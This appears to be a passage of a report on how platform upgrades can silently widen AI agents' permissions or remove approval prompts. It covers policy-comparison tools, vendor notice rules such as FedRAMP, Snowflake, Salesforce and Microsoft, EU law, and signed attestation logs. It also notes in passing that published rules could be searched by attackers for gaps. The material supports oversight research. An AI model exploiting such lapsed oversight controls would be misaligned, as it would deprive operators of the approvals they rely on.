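Cedar can only return allow or deny, so it has no direct equivalent of an approval prompt. The shop could instead write two policies, one for what the agent may do at all and one for what it may do without approval. Comparing each policy with its earlier version would show any added access and any actions that no longer need approval. If a platform's agent rules are written in Cedar, a customer can compare them without translating them first.

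This kind of comparison could become more important as AI models write more policies. Vatsa and colleagues tested 200 cases in which a correct Cedar policy already existed. When a model wrote the policy directly from the written requirements, the result was equivalent to the correct policy in 132 cases. AutoCedar, which has a person or a second model review small parts of the requirements first, raised this to 178. A person reading the incorrect policies might not have noticed the errors, because a policy can look sensible and still grant access that nobody approved.

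A comparison can't find a mistake that both versions share. In AutoCedar's example, a musician wants to let the producer and the members of one particular band download an album. If both policies record "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download it, and the tool would correctly report that the policies are equivalent.

### When one action uses up another's permission

Looking at requests one at a time can also mislead if permissions run out. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies agents with limited permissions, such as permission to send one email or make one deletion. It shows that giving such an agent more access can stop it from finishing its work.

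Suppose the shop wants its agent to delete two customer records, A and B, once each. It stores a permission for one deletion of B, followed by a permission for one deletion of A. The platform always counts each deletion against the first permission that covers it and still has a use left. The administrator then widens the first permission to cover either record.

| Deletions the agent attempts | Original permissions | After widening the first |
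|---|---|---|
| B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
| A, then B | both allowed | only A allowed |
| A, then A again | only the first allowed | both allowed |

In the second row, deleting A now uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B. In the third row, the agent can delete A twice, perhaps after somebody has restored it. Comparing single requests would show no change, because a new task can still start by deleting either record.

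To find such problems, Agenra compares whole sequences of actions. An upgrade preserves the agent's existing work if

sequences allowed before ⊆ sequences allowed after

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 policy revisions they had written themselves, including all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy and changes to quotas, resources and other limits. A separately written program explored every allowed sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved the existing work and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. Its quicker method, which checks for a few kinds of harmless edit, covered 16 of the 21. For the other five, it had to track how each sequence would use up the old and new permissions.

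A revision that preserves an agent's existing work can still be unsafe. In one test, an agent could send a report once, with a person's approval. Raising the limit to two sends kept every sequence of actions that was allowed before, but also permitted a second approved send. Before an upgrade, the shop would need to know whether the agent can still do its job and whether it can now do something it shouldn't.

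In another experiment, the researchers systematically altered policies to produce 67 variants and examined what each allowed an agent to do. Five variants allowed a forbidden action, 22 prevented useful work, and two did both. Agenra rejected seven as invalid before analyzing them. The remaining 31 gave the same verdicts as before, but they may still have differed in other ways, because the analysis checked only whether at least one forbidden sequence and at least one useful sequence existed. A variant that blocked one of several ways to finish a task could therefore look unchanged.

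Checking a revision took about a tenth of a second, but exploring every possible workflow was much slower. For the report-sending agent, searching workflows of up to six steps took 0.8 seconds, and searching those of up to eight took about two and a half minutes. The guarantees depend on the agent making one call at a time and on Agenra's Python code translating each policy correctly. Because Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the 51 revisions themselves, the results do not measure how often real updates cause these problems.

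### Comparing declared fields

Some oversight settings don't affect which requests the platform allows. If an upgrade turned off the shop's log, all 12 answers in the earlier table could stay the same. A comparison of permitted requests would miss this change, but a structured description of the agent could include the log setting.

*AgentRiskBOM* proposes a structured description of an agent, modeled on the lists of components that software companies keep. It has separate fields for the agent's tools, level of autonomy, approval rules, memory, credentials and logging. Each field has a fixed type, so a program comparing two versions can report "approval rule removed" or "logging turned off" instead of "line 48 changed".

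To test the comparison, the researchers described 13 open-source agents and made as many as three random changes to each description. The changes included adding a tool, raising the level of autonomy, removing an approval rule and turning off logging. The program found all 33 changes and classified each one correctly.

This perfect score comes from a test in which the researchers changed the same fields that the program compares. It shows that the format can represent these changes, but not that it would reveal a change in a running product. AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations and lets people mark a field as unknown. If the log's status is "unknown" both before and after an upgrade, the comparison finds no difference.

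The shop's description would probably also stay the same through the upgrade in the 12-request example. It would still list the same tools and an approval requirement for refunds until somebody noticed that the requirement was gone. The format is more useful for changes the shop makes itself, such as adding a tool or giving the agent a broader credential, if the staff update the description each time.

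### A correct proof about the wrong rules

Margrave, AWS and Cedar normally compare two texts interpreted by the same rules. In the notation used earlier, they compare E(c, v) with E(c′, v). After a vendor's upgrade, the customer needs to compare E(c, v) with E(c, v′), which is the same text interpreted by the old and new rules.

If the shop gave such a tool its four stored rules twice, the tool would correctly prove them equivalent, because any text is equivalent to itself when interpreted the same way. But the proof would not reveal the five answers that changed. To find those, the tool would need two translations of the rules into logic, one for each version of the platform.

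Even for AWS's own policies, whether a real request is allowed may depend on information outside the policy text. AWS says its check examines only the policies it receives and can't determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organization.

A model of someone else's software can also be wrong in small ways. Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on a real update to Dyad, a tool for building apps with AI, that raised the free limit from five messages to ten. Agenra certified that the higher limit preserved all existing sequences. But when the researchers ran Dyad's code, they found that it gives back a message if sending fails and resets the limit after a certain time, and their model did neither. The certificate was still valid for successful messages within one period, but the researchers learned of that restriction only because they had Dyad's code.

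Customers of a closed platform usually have to reconstruct its rules from documentation, which may leave out fallback values. The shop could still build a rough model, use a solver to find the requests whose outcomes are most likely to change, and send those to the platform as tests. If the platform's decision differed from the model's, the administrator would know that the model or the platform was wrong, but not which.

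### What a vendor could publish

The simplest help would be a list of fallback values for each version, in a form that software can read. For the shop's upgrade, two entries would have been enough to work out all five differences:

| If this entry is missing | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | customers only | all records |
| Approval | ask | allow |

The list would also need to include which rule takes precedence when two conflict and the order in which the platform applies its checks. It would still omit defects the vendor doesn't know about, so AWS would not have listed the missing server check in Amazon Quick.

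A more complete option is an executable model, a small program that makes the same permission decisions as the platform but does none of its other work. Cedar already has one, which is about a tenth the size of the production code, according to the project behind Lean, a proof-checking language. The project also says AWS compares the model with the production code on millions of random inputs. If an agent platform published such a model for every version, customers could run their own settings through the old and new models before upgrading. To use a solver, someone would also have to translate each model into logic.

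That translation could take a lot of work. Torlak reports spending 158 hours on the models for SymCert and 505 hours on the proofs, about four months for one person. Cedar was an unusually easy case, because its designers had planned for this kind of analysis and had already written a formal description of the language. An agent platform whose checks are scattered through ordinary code written over many years would probably take much longer. A vendor could skip the proofs and publish only the model, which would give customers weaker assurance but still be useful.

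Vendors may also hesitate to publish their rules because an attacker could search them for gaps. Before an upgrade, a vendor could instead apply both versions of its rules to each customer's stored configuration and send that customer a list of the answers that differ. The shop would receive five lines and wouldn't need to know how the platform works, but it would have to trust the vendor's result.

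AWS did something similar on a very large scale when it replaced the engine that decides whether to allow customers' requests, as Rungta (2024) describes in the announcement of a conference talk. AWS considered it critical that the change did not affect users, so it tested the new engine for months. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that the final comparison covered 10¹⁵ samples from production. If the old and new engines had disagreed on one in a trillion of those requests, AWS would have seen about 1,000 disagreements. It could still have missed a difference in a rare setting that no customer used during the test.

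An agent vendor would have far fewer requests to replay, so solvers could help. Replaying a month of the shop's requests would show that customer refunds no longer need approval, but those requests might not include an attempt to refund a staff member. A solver could find that case even if nobody had ever tried it.

None of these methods fully covers a platform that leaves some decisions to an AI classifier, as Claude Code does in auto mode. A classifier has no short set of rules to translate into a formula, and its answer to the same command may vary. A vendor could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of commands and publish how often they disagreed, along with the commands that only the new one allowed.

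## What must vendors tell customers about changed settings?

Most customers have no general right to be told when an update changes what their agents may do. The most detailed rules come from FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, but they guarantee notice only to FedRAMP and to agencies that use the service. An online shop, for example, would depend for notice on its vendor's own policy, its contract, and laws written mainly for other problems.

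### What FedRAMP requires providers to explain

FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires providers to explain how to configure their services securely. The rules took effect on 1 March 2026, and a grace period ended on 1 July. Only the first two items below are mandatory:

| What the provider offers | Status |
|---|---|
| Instructions for top-level administrator accounts | Mandatory |
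| Explanation of security settings that only those accounts can change | Mandatory |
| Explanation of security settings that only privileged accounts can change | Recommended |
| Secure default values when those accounts are new | Recommended |
| A way to compare current settings with the secure defaults | Recommended |
| Machine-readable export of all security settings | Recommended |
| Version history of the recommended defaults | Recommended |

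According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), a definition added in September lets providers depart from a recommendation for a valid reason, but they must weigh the consequences and document the decision. So an agency that needs an export may still not get one. The changelog lists no substantive change to the guide's rules up to 1 December.

FedRAMP (2026) defines a top-level administrative account as the one with the most access in a customer's organization, typically with complete control over the service. A privileged account has elevated rights for some administrative functions. Both definitions also cover roles that give people these rights.

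The guide doesn't mention agents, so whether it covers an agent setting depends on who can change that setting. If only a top-level administrator can turn agents off for a whole agency, the provider must explain the switch. If the provider later lets a lower administrator role use the same switch, explaining it is recommended but no longer required. The guide neither requires nor recommends explaining a setting that any employee can change while building an agent, such as whose credentials a tool uses.

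FedRAMP's *RFC-0015 Recommended Secure Configuration Standard*, an earlier draft of the rule, would have required providers to explain every setting reserved for top-level administrators. The final rule covers only the "security-related" ones, so a provider could argue that an approval prompt for refunds is a business workflow and leave it out.

The recommended tools would also miss some silent changes. Like ScubaGear's report, a comparison with secure defaults doesn't show what changed since last week. The version history covers the values a provider recommends, which may differ from its fallback values. A provider that had always recommended writing "ask" explicitly could change the fallback to "allow" without adding anything to the history.

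### When a provider has to announce a change

A separate set of rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), covers changes that are likely to have a substantive effect on a service's security or privacy. The provider assigns each one to a category, which determines the deadlines. All of them are in business days:

| Category | Example | Notice before | Notice after |
|---|---|---|---|
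| Routine recurring | Ordinary patch | None | None |
| Adaptive | Software update with known breaking changes | None | Within 10 days of finishing |
| Transformative | New capability that alters the service's risks | 30 days for initial plans, 10 for final plans | Within 5 days of finishing, and again within 5 days of verifying the result |

A change that would move the whole service to a different certification class needs a new assessment instead. In an emergency, a provider can make any change and send the notices afterward.

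Each notice must summarize the effect on customers, including any change in what they are responsible for configuring. Providers must publish notices in machine-readable form and keep them available for 12 months, so a new administrator could still find a notice like the one about Purview that Microsoft let expire.

Most existing services don't have to follow these rules yet. FedRAMP has two types of certification, the older Rev5 and the newer 20x. The rules have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026, and will apply to new Rev5 certifications and all existing certifications from 1 January 2027. Existing 20x services have until their first independent assessment started after that date to comply, and the Rev5 grace period runs until 1 June 2027.

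For many changes, the new rules give agencies less warning than the old ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that providers previously had to give 30 days' notice before any significant change. Now only transformative changes require advance notice. The notice period for adaptive changes starts only when the provider finishes making them. If a rollout takes four weeks, the first agency to receive the change could have it for six weeks before the notice is due.

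Whether customers get advance notice therefore depends largely on how the vendor categorizes the change. Suppose a federal agency uses the same platform as the shop, and the vendor changes the fallback value for a missing approval entry from "ask" to "allow". The edit might take ten minutes and go out with the weekly release. The vendor could announce nothing, treating the edit as a normal improvement from its regular development cycle, which is one of FedRAMP's examples of a routine change. It could instead decide that losing approvals alters the service's risks and announce the change six weeks ahead.

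The second reading seems better, since FedRAMP defines transformative changes by the security risks they introduce. But the provider decides, and it must consider whether a change is routine before considering whether it is transformative. It must keep a record of its reasoning for FedRAMP, though agencies don't automatically see it. An accidental change, such as the flaws in Okta's two releases, would presumably be released as routine because nobody had noticed it.

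FedRAMP requires notice for two categories of change, adaptive and transformative, and gives one AI example of each. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose agency data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects agency data in a different way is transformative, for example if it sends the data to another company or uses it for training.

These examples classify changes by what happens to the data, which is reasonable for privacy but less useful for oversight. An agent with a new model may act differently within the same permissions, and agencies might not learn of the new model until two weeks after the change. Removing an approval prompt fits neither example, because it adds no model and may not send data anywhere new.

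### Snowflake's notice about missing tools

Commercial vendors set their own rules for notifying customers. One of the clearest notices comes from Snowflake (2026), which sells a cloud platform for storing and analyzing data. Until 2 September 2026, its agents refused to run if the user's role lacked access to any one of several common kinds of tool. From that date, they run with whatever tools the role can access and show a warning for each one it can't access.

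Suppose the shop ran its support agent on Snowflake with one tool for reading customer records and another for refunds, and trainees could access only the first. Before the change, the agent refused every question from trainees, but afterward it looks up customer records for them. Snowflake says nobody gains any privileges, which is true because the trainees' role could always read those records. But a manager who had seen the refusals might have relied on them to keep trainees away from the agent.

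The notice describes the behavior before and after, gives Snowflake's reasons and includes the code for keeping the old behavior. It also warns that applications that relied on an error message to detect missing permissions will no longer receive it, because the request now succeeds with a warning.

However, a customer who wants to decline has to edit each agent's specification, because Snowflake offers no switch for the whole account. If users rely on a fixed version of an agent, the customer has to create a new version with the setting and direct users to it. The notice has no publication date, so it is unclear how long customers had to do this.

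### Eight weeks to test, with exceptions

Snowflake's *Behavior change policy* provides more time for many other changes, which are grouped into monthly bundles. Each bundle is off for at least four weeks unless an administrator turns it on to test it, then on for at least four more weeks unless an administrator turns it off. After that, it applies to everyone.

In practice, a bundle can take longer to become compulsory. Snowflake's *2026_06 Bundle (Generally enabled)* (2026) describes one that arrived in late July and became compulsory in mid-October, about 11 weeks later. Administrators could only accept or postpone the bundle as a whole, so postponing one unwanted change meant postponing the others. Snowflake added one more change a week after publishing the final list, and it warns that it may not announce emergency or low-impact changes in advance.

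Several changes to agents in 2026 came outside the bundles. Snowflake's *Unbundled behavior changes* includes these:

- In late July, every user gained the right to run agent tasks by default.
- From 26 October, agents could by default use a dashboard's own data sources when answering questions about it.
- In the week of 19 October, Snowflake planned to stop requiring a separate role for its coding assistant, with "no testing or opt-out period".

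Administrators can reverse the first two. For agent tasks, Snowflake (2026) gives the command that withdraws the right from everyone and says the new default "reduces onboarding friction". An earlier Snowflake notice also said that no role previously held this right by default. The current version omits this, so a new administrator can't tell from it that access widened.

Snowflake's impact scores are a poor guide to changes in oversight settings because they mainly measure how much customers have to adjust. If everyone gains a permission, nobody has to adjust anything, so the change can score low. A customer that tested only high-scoring changes could miss the ones that matter most for oversight.

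### Salesforce and Microsoft

Salesforce lists upcoming behavior changes as "release updates" on a page in its settings. Salesforce's *Be Release Ready for Summer '26* recommends checking this page when the sandbox preview begins, which was 8 May for that release. Administrators can then test new features with their own customizations. But Salesforce Ben, a trade site, notes that Salesforce turns on some updates automatically when a release arrives. Administrators can prepare for those updates but generally can't refuse them permanently.

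The dates need checking too. The Summer '26 guide gives some customers a deadline of 8 January to join the May preview, a date that probably belongs to the previous release. For the following release, Salesforce's *Winter '27 Release* lists 19 August for reviewing the release notes and 27 August as the deadline for refreshing a sandbox, which gave administrators eight days to decide what to test. According to Salesforce Ben, Salesforce sometimes delays or cancels an update, so a customer who prepared for one may have to check again.

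Microsoft announces changes to its office software in a message center for administrators. *Modernizing Change Management for Microsoft 365 Customers* (Barber, 2026) introduced a new system in April, starting with Copilot. The new system replaces the 30-day notices for major changes with more structured posts and a choice of release schedules.

Customers can't easily tell how much warning they will now get. Microsoft's *What's new in Message center* (2026) promises "launch-day announcements instead of early notifications". Jain (2026), in *How Microsoft Is Modernising M365 Change Management*, reports from a webinar with Microsoft staff that posts will appear a week before a release. Another Microsoft help page still promises at least 30 days' notice for major updates that require action. Administrators have to guess whether this older promise still applies to products other than Copilot.

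Customers can regain some time by choosing "deferred release", which delays eligible major Copilot features by 30 days, according to Microsoft (2026). They can't choose which of these features to defer, but they can put some users on the standard schedule. Since the summer, they have been able to do this with groups of up to 100 people (Microsoft, *Enabling group support for M365 Copilot Release preferences experience*, 2026). If the shop put its administrator on the standard schedule and everyone else on the deferred one, the administrator would have a month to test each eligible feature.

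The new posts are also better organized, with sections for default settings, effects on existing policies, and compliance, and they indicate whether a feature is on by default. But compliance administrators and administrators of privileged roles can't read the message center unless someone gives them another role with access. At many companies, these are probably the people who most need to know when a permission is widened.

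| Practice | Lead time | Clarity | Testing | Ability to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's bundles | At least 8 weeks | Good, but scores favor disruptive changes | At least 4 weeks before the default changes | Whole bundle, temporarily |
| Snowflake's missing-tools notice | Unclear | Very good | Agent by agent | Agent by agent |
| Salesforce's release updates | Usually weeks | Fair, with some unreliable dates | In a sandbox | Usually only until enforcement |
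| Microsoft's Copilot posts | None to a week on the standard schedule | Good structure, conflicting promises | With a small group | 30-day delay for eligible features |

Snowflake's bundles are the best model for giving customers time to test changes, and its missing-tools notice is the best for letting them decline changes. It would be better still to combine the two, so that customers get eight weeks to test each change to an agent and a separate switch for each one.

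### The Facebook case

The closest US legal precedent is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Facebook. In December 2009, Facebook made public some information that users might have restricted, such as their friend lists. The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged in 2011 that Facebook had acted deceptively by guiding users through the change without adequately telling them that it overrode their earlier choices. It also alleged that Facebook had acted unfairly by applying the change, without users' informed consent, to information it had already collected.

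Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's final order, issued in 2012, required the company to get users' explicit consent before sharing their private information with others in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. In 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty for violations of that order.

The case is relevant to agents because it treated a user's saved choice as something the company couldn't override without clearly telling the user. Consent also protects users better than notice does, since users who miss the message keep their old settings. However, the order bound only Facebook and covered only consumers' private information. An update that let the shop's agent issue refunds without approval might not expose any private information. The shop would have a better argument if the vendor had promised to keep the approval prompt.

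### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding a result or stopping the system. The instructions for use must describe these oversight measures. If an update changed a system in a way its maker hadn't planned for, and the system no longer met the Act's requirements, the maker would need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system complies before it goes on the market.

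None of these duties apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into other products.

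The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review (2026). An agent that ranks the shop's job applicants would probably qualify, but one that answers customers and issues refunds probably wouldn't. If the shop built the hiring agent itself on a vendor's platform, the shop could be legally responsible as its maker. In that case, the Act requires the shop and the vendor to agree in writing on the information and technical help the shop needs to comply. The shop could sensibly use that agreement to require notice of changed approval settings.

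The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses defaults more directly. It requires products with digital elements, including software, to come with secure default settings. Makers must also deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. This could help a customer like the shop, which might otherwise have to skip security fixes to avoid a change such as Claude Code's new starting mode.

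As adopted in 2024, the Act applies most of these duties from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, and to inform affected users. A missing approval prompt that nobody has exploited would not normally trigger that duty.

The Act also covers cloud services that a product needs in order to work, such as the server behind a downloaded app. It generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a web browser. The Act is therefore more likely to cover a coding agent installed on a developer's computer than the shop's support platform, even though both may have the same kind of approval setting.

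### What the shop could demand

Suppose the vendor changes its fallback value and the shop's refunds no longer need approval. These rules would give the shop little help:

| Rules | Would the vendor have to tell the shop? |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP | No, because the shop is not a federal agency |
| US consumer-protection law | Perhaps, if the change broke a promise or was unfair |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because a refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk |
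| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not, if the platform works only through a browser |

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires a vendor that processes personal data for the shop to tell the shop about a breach of that data, but a permission that has become too wide is not necessarily a breach. FedRAMP's incident rules leave a similar gap because they cover actual or likely effects on the confidentiality or integrity of agency data. AWS could have made the same decision not to notify under those rules, since it maintained that the missing check in Amazon Quick put no customer data at risk.

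The shop could try to close the gap in its contract. It could require notice before any deliberate change that widens the agent's permissions, meaning that

E(c, v′)(r) > E(c, v)(r) for at least one request r

Under such a clause, the vendor would have to announce the new fallback value even if the edit was small, because it would change customer refunds from "ask" to "allow". A small shop may lack the bargaining power to get this clause, but a large customer might get it, and the vendor could then offer the same notices to everyone.

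### Why vendors give less notice

The best reason for a vendor to act before telling customers is an urgent repair, because announcing a security hole 30 days before closing it gives attackers a month to use it. Urgency doesn't justify staying silent afterward, and FedRAMP requires providers to supply the missing notices once an emergency is over. Most urgent security fixes tighten access, so they are little excuse for widening an agent's permissions without warning.

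Another reason is the volume of Microsoft's announcements, which Jain reports rose from 1,500 to 2,000 in one year. At five minutes each, reading 2,000 would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Microsoft advises customers to evaluate only high-impact changes and let most of the others proceed with little review. This advice is practical only if "high-impact" includes changes that give agents more freedom without disrupting anyone. If 2 percent of the announcements widened a permission and Microsoft labeled them clearly, an administrator could read those 40 in under three and a half hours.

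Speed also makes early notice harder. Jain writes that Microsoft now takes some features from idea to release in under 60 days, so a 30-day notice would have to go out when a feature was only half finished. A vendor could finish the feature, announce it accurately and wait before releasing it. Microsoft's deferred release shows that it can already do this for some customers. Office Watch (2026) complained that the rollout of Microsoft's new system began on the day of the announcement, although Microsoft planned to use the system for Copilot features only from late May.

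Sending more notices also doesn't help if they are vague. In the comments under Barber's post, an administrator complained that most messages seemed to be AI-generated and no longer explained how a change would affect different users. Barber replied that Microsoft uses AI to help write them but people still review every one, and suggested a new tool that lets AI assistants search the announcements. The administrator answered that the quality had fallen considerably over the past year or so and that a search tool wouldn't fix it. An assistant can find the right notice quickly, but if Microsoft left out that an agent no longer asks for approval, the assistant probably can't supply that information.

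## What can an attestation of agent settings prove?

An attestation can prove that somebody made a statement about an agent's settings at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the statement was true depends on what the signer could observe. If a vendor gives little notice of changes, these records can still help its customers settle what the platform allowed on a given day.

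### Building a record

The online shop could build an attestation for its support agent in five steps:

1. Export the settings and write them in a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order and no optional spaces.
2. Compute a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint of the text.
3. Add the platform's version, the time, and the results of a set of test requests.
4. Sign the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and whether it has changed.
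5. Add the record to a log that reveals later edits.

Without a standard form, two exports of the same settings could have different hashes just because the entries were in a different order. But standardizing the export must not change the settings it records. If the export filled in the missing approval entry for refunds with "ask", the record would contain a value the shop had never stored. *KYA* describes a related problem: if a program turns a date into ordinary text before hashing it, an attacker could later replace the date with that text without changing the hash. Recording the type of each such value prevents this.

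SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different texts with the same hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the settings are the same.

To make edits visible, each entry in the log includes a link computed from the entry before it:

link(n) = hash(link(n − 1) + record(n))

where + means joining the texts. If somebody edits Monday's record, every later link stops matching. However, the shop could recompute all the links in its own log, so it should regularly send the newest one to an outsider, such as its auditor.

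Here are two records for the upgrade that changes the fallback value for a missing approval entry from "ask" to "allow". The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Monday, before the upgrade | Tuesday, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the settings | 7c1e…04ab | 7c1e…04ab |
| Platform version, according to the vendor | 1 | 2 |
| Time | 22:00 | 22:00 |
| Hash of the list of tests | e05b…9d31 | e05b…9d31 |
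| Test: refund of 80 euros | ask | allow |
| Test: deletion of a customer record | deny | deny |
| Link to the previous entry | 19f2…c670 | b8d4…2e15 |
| Signer | Shop's administrator | Shop's administrator |

The settings have the same hash on both days. Without the test results, an auditor could see that the vendor had upgraded the platform but not that refunds no longer needed approval.

### Four claims and who could sign them

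| Claim | Evidence needed | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| The platform stored these settings | A complete export and its hash | The shop or the vendor |
| The platform was running this software version | Deployment records, or a measurement by the server's hardware | The vendor |
| The platform refused these test requests | The requests, responses and times | The shop or an outside tester |
| The platform can't allow any forbidden request | A proof that covers every request, and evidence that the running software follows the rules in the proof | The vendor, perhaps with an outside reviewer |

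The shop can sign a claim about its stored settings only if the vendor lets it export all of them, and even FedRAMP only recommends that vendors allow this. The vendor is better placed to sign because it can read its own database.

The shop cannot directly see which software is running on the vendor's servers. It sees a version number that the vendor reports, and during a gradual rollout two employees might reach different versions in the same minute. Hardware can provide stronger evidence. One definition of attestation used by the US standards agency NIST is a signature over "measurements securely stored in hardware". A chip in the server could record the hash of the program that started there and sign it. The shop would still need evidence that this server handled its request.

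A tester can get results without the vendor's help, but could leave out the unfavorable ones. To prevent this, the tester can record a hash of the full test list in the log before running the tests, then publish a result for every test on the list.

Passing the tests doesn't show that every other request is safe. Suppose the platform wrongly allows 1 percent of all forbidden requests, and the shop picks its tests at random from those requests. The chance that 32 tests find nothing wrong is

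0.99³² ≈ 0.72

The shop would need 299 tests to bring that chance below 5 percent. Carefully chosen tests should do better, but they would still cover only a sample of cases.

To rule out every exception, the vendor would have to show that

E(c, v)(r) = deny for every forbidden request r

The kind of solver used for semantic diffs can prove this for a model of the platform's rules. The vendor would also have to show that its servers follow the model, and to state any assumptions next to its signature.

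*KYA* cites a 2025 result by Aran Nayebi that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever cause a catastrophe. The narrower claim about permissions can still be provable, because access rules can be simple enough to analyze completely, as Cedar's are. But such a proof doesn't show that the agent will use its permitted actions well.

### Hashed settings and exercised oversight in KYA

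*KYA*, short for "Know Your Agents", describes open-source software from Veldt Labs that implements several of these steps. The software computes a SHA-256 hash over 18 fields that affect an agent's policy, including its instructions, model, tools, required roles and level of human oversight. It leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details so that the hash doesn't change during normal use. The list printed in the paper has 19 fields, though. An auditor would have to find out which count is right before checking a hash, because one extra field would change the hash.

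If the hash has changed, the software looks up the approved definition and compares it with the current one field by field. An operator then reviews this structural diff, which shows what changed, such as the model or a particular tool. Renaming the agent also triggers a review, because the name is one of the hashed fields, but the diff shows that only the name changed.

The shop's upgrade would not trigger a review. The hashed fields include neither the platform's version nor its fallback values, so the hash would stay the same.

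Another part of the software might reveal the problem, because it records both the declared level of human oversight for each run and the level the agent actually ran with. The paper gives the example of an agent set to "hybrid" oversight that runs without a person 90 percent of the time. Suppose supervisors at the shop approved all 40 refunds in the week before the upgrade and none of the 40 in the week after. Human oversight would have stopped even though the declared level was unchanged. The shop would learn this only after paying some refunds, and only if the software correctly recorded whether a person had been involved.

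An operator can sign the hash of an approved definition, and auditors can check that signature with a public key. The log is weaker because the same secret key both creates and checks its entries. The operator holds that key and could edit an entry, then recompute every entry after it, although one passage in the paper suggests that not even the operator can rewrite the log. The paper assumes a trusted operator in its threat model and leaves confirmation by an outside notary for later. For now, customers who need outsiders to check the log have to publish its latest hash somewhere else.

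Veldt Labs tested nine stages of the software's work, including drift detection and log verification, on four databases, and all 36 combinations passed. The logs also passed verification after a test with 20 programs writing at once. In a separate test, the software blocked or flagged 1,068 of 1,200 attack prompts, although a flag doesn't stop the agent's action. These results suggest the software works as designed, but none of the tests covered whether it would detect a change in how a vendor interprets stored settings. According to the paper, drift detection also misses a provider's changes to a model's behavior, a tool that starts returning different data, and changes to the documents an agent searches.

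### Which evidence still applies after a change

After an edit, the shop also has to decide which old test results and approvals it can still rely on. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a model for this. Each prompt, tool, model and policy is a separate item, and every edit creates a new revision with its own hash. A baseline lists the exact revision of every item, such as revision 7 of the agent's instructions and revision 3 of its refund tool. Four linked graphs represent the dependencies between items, the history of revisions, the evidence about them and what happened when the agent ran.

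If the shop edits the instructions, the model marks the agent and its workflow as affected, so the shop knows to review them again. It follows the whole chain of dependencies, because checking only the items directly connected to the change can miss some. In one test with 13 items, a change affected nine, but a check of direct connections found only six. The model also separates missing evidence from poor quality, so an untested refund rule doesn't look like one that failed its tests.

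Quessadda-Vial implemented the model in Python and ran 27 scenarios on each of three toolkits for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Several scenarios contained deliberate faults, such as a missing dependency or configuration drift, that the software was supposed to detect. Two scenarios exposed disagreements between the specification and the software, which led to changes in the model's rules. In the final runs, every result matched the expected one on all three toolkits.

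The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the rules, the software and the expected answers all came from the same study. Quessadda-Vial acknowledges this and leaves tests on large industrial systems and native support for protocols such as MCP to future work. The model would miss the shop's upgrade unless the shop listed the platform's version as an item and learned that the version had changed.

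CrewAI doesn't expose its full structure to other programs, so the software that connects it to the model has to supply some of the information. Quessadda-Vial therefore labels each property as preserved from the toolkit, declared by the connecting software, approximated or unsupported. Similar labels would be worth including in any attestation, because the shop's auditor could then tell which settings a program had read from the platform and which somebody had only described.

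### What supply-chain standards supply

Software companies already sign records of how they build their programs. In-toto is a common format for these records, and SLSA is an industry specification that sorts security guarantees into levels. According to *Verified Builds*, a guide to signing software, a SLSA provenance record is a signed in-toto statement that identifies a program's source code and the system that built the program. SLSA version 1.2 also has levels for source code. Level 2 focuses on the code's history and origin, and level 3 on continuously enforcing technical controls.

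These records are useful for a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer, because the employer has the program and can check that its hash matches the vendor's build record. The shop can't do this for its hosted support agent because it never receives the program. Even if the vendor published a flawless build record for version 2, the shop couldn't use it to find out whether version 2 had handled a particular refund, or that a missing approval entry now meant "allow".

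The standards also lack a shared way to describe agent settings. Quessadda-Vial notes that they mainly cover packages, builds and deployed files, not an agent's prompts, policies and tools. SLSA offers a way to express verified properties that don't fit its existing levels. A vendor could perhaps use it for a statement such as "refunds need approval", but someone would first have to define exactly what the statement means and how to check it.

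A suitable standard for the log already exists. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines this standard, SCITT, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The shop would sign a statement and send it to a transparency service. If the statement meets the service's admission rules, the service adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt, which an auditor can verify without contacting the service. If the service showed the shop one history and the auditor another, the two could discover this by comparing their proofs. Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already works in much the same way.

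The service doesn't check whether the shop's statement is true, and may be unable to read it, because the shop can encrypt the contents. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but holds them accountable. The standard also doesn't cover how people find out about new statements, so a vendor could register an accurate notice about its new fallback value without any customer seeing it.

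### Pinning tool descriptions

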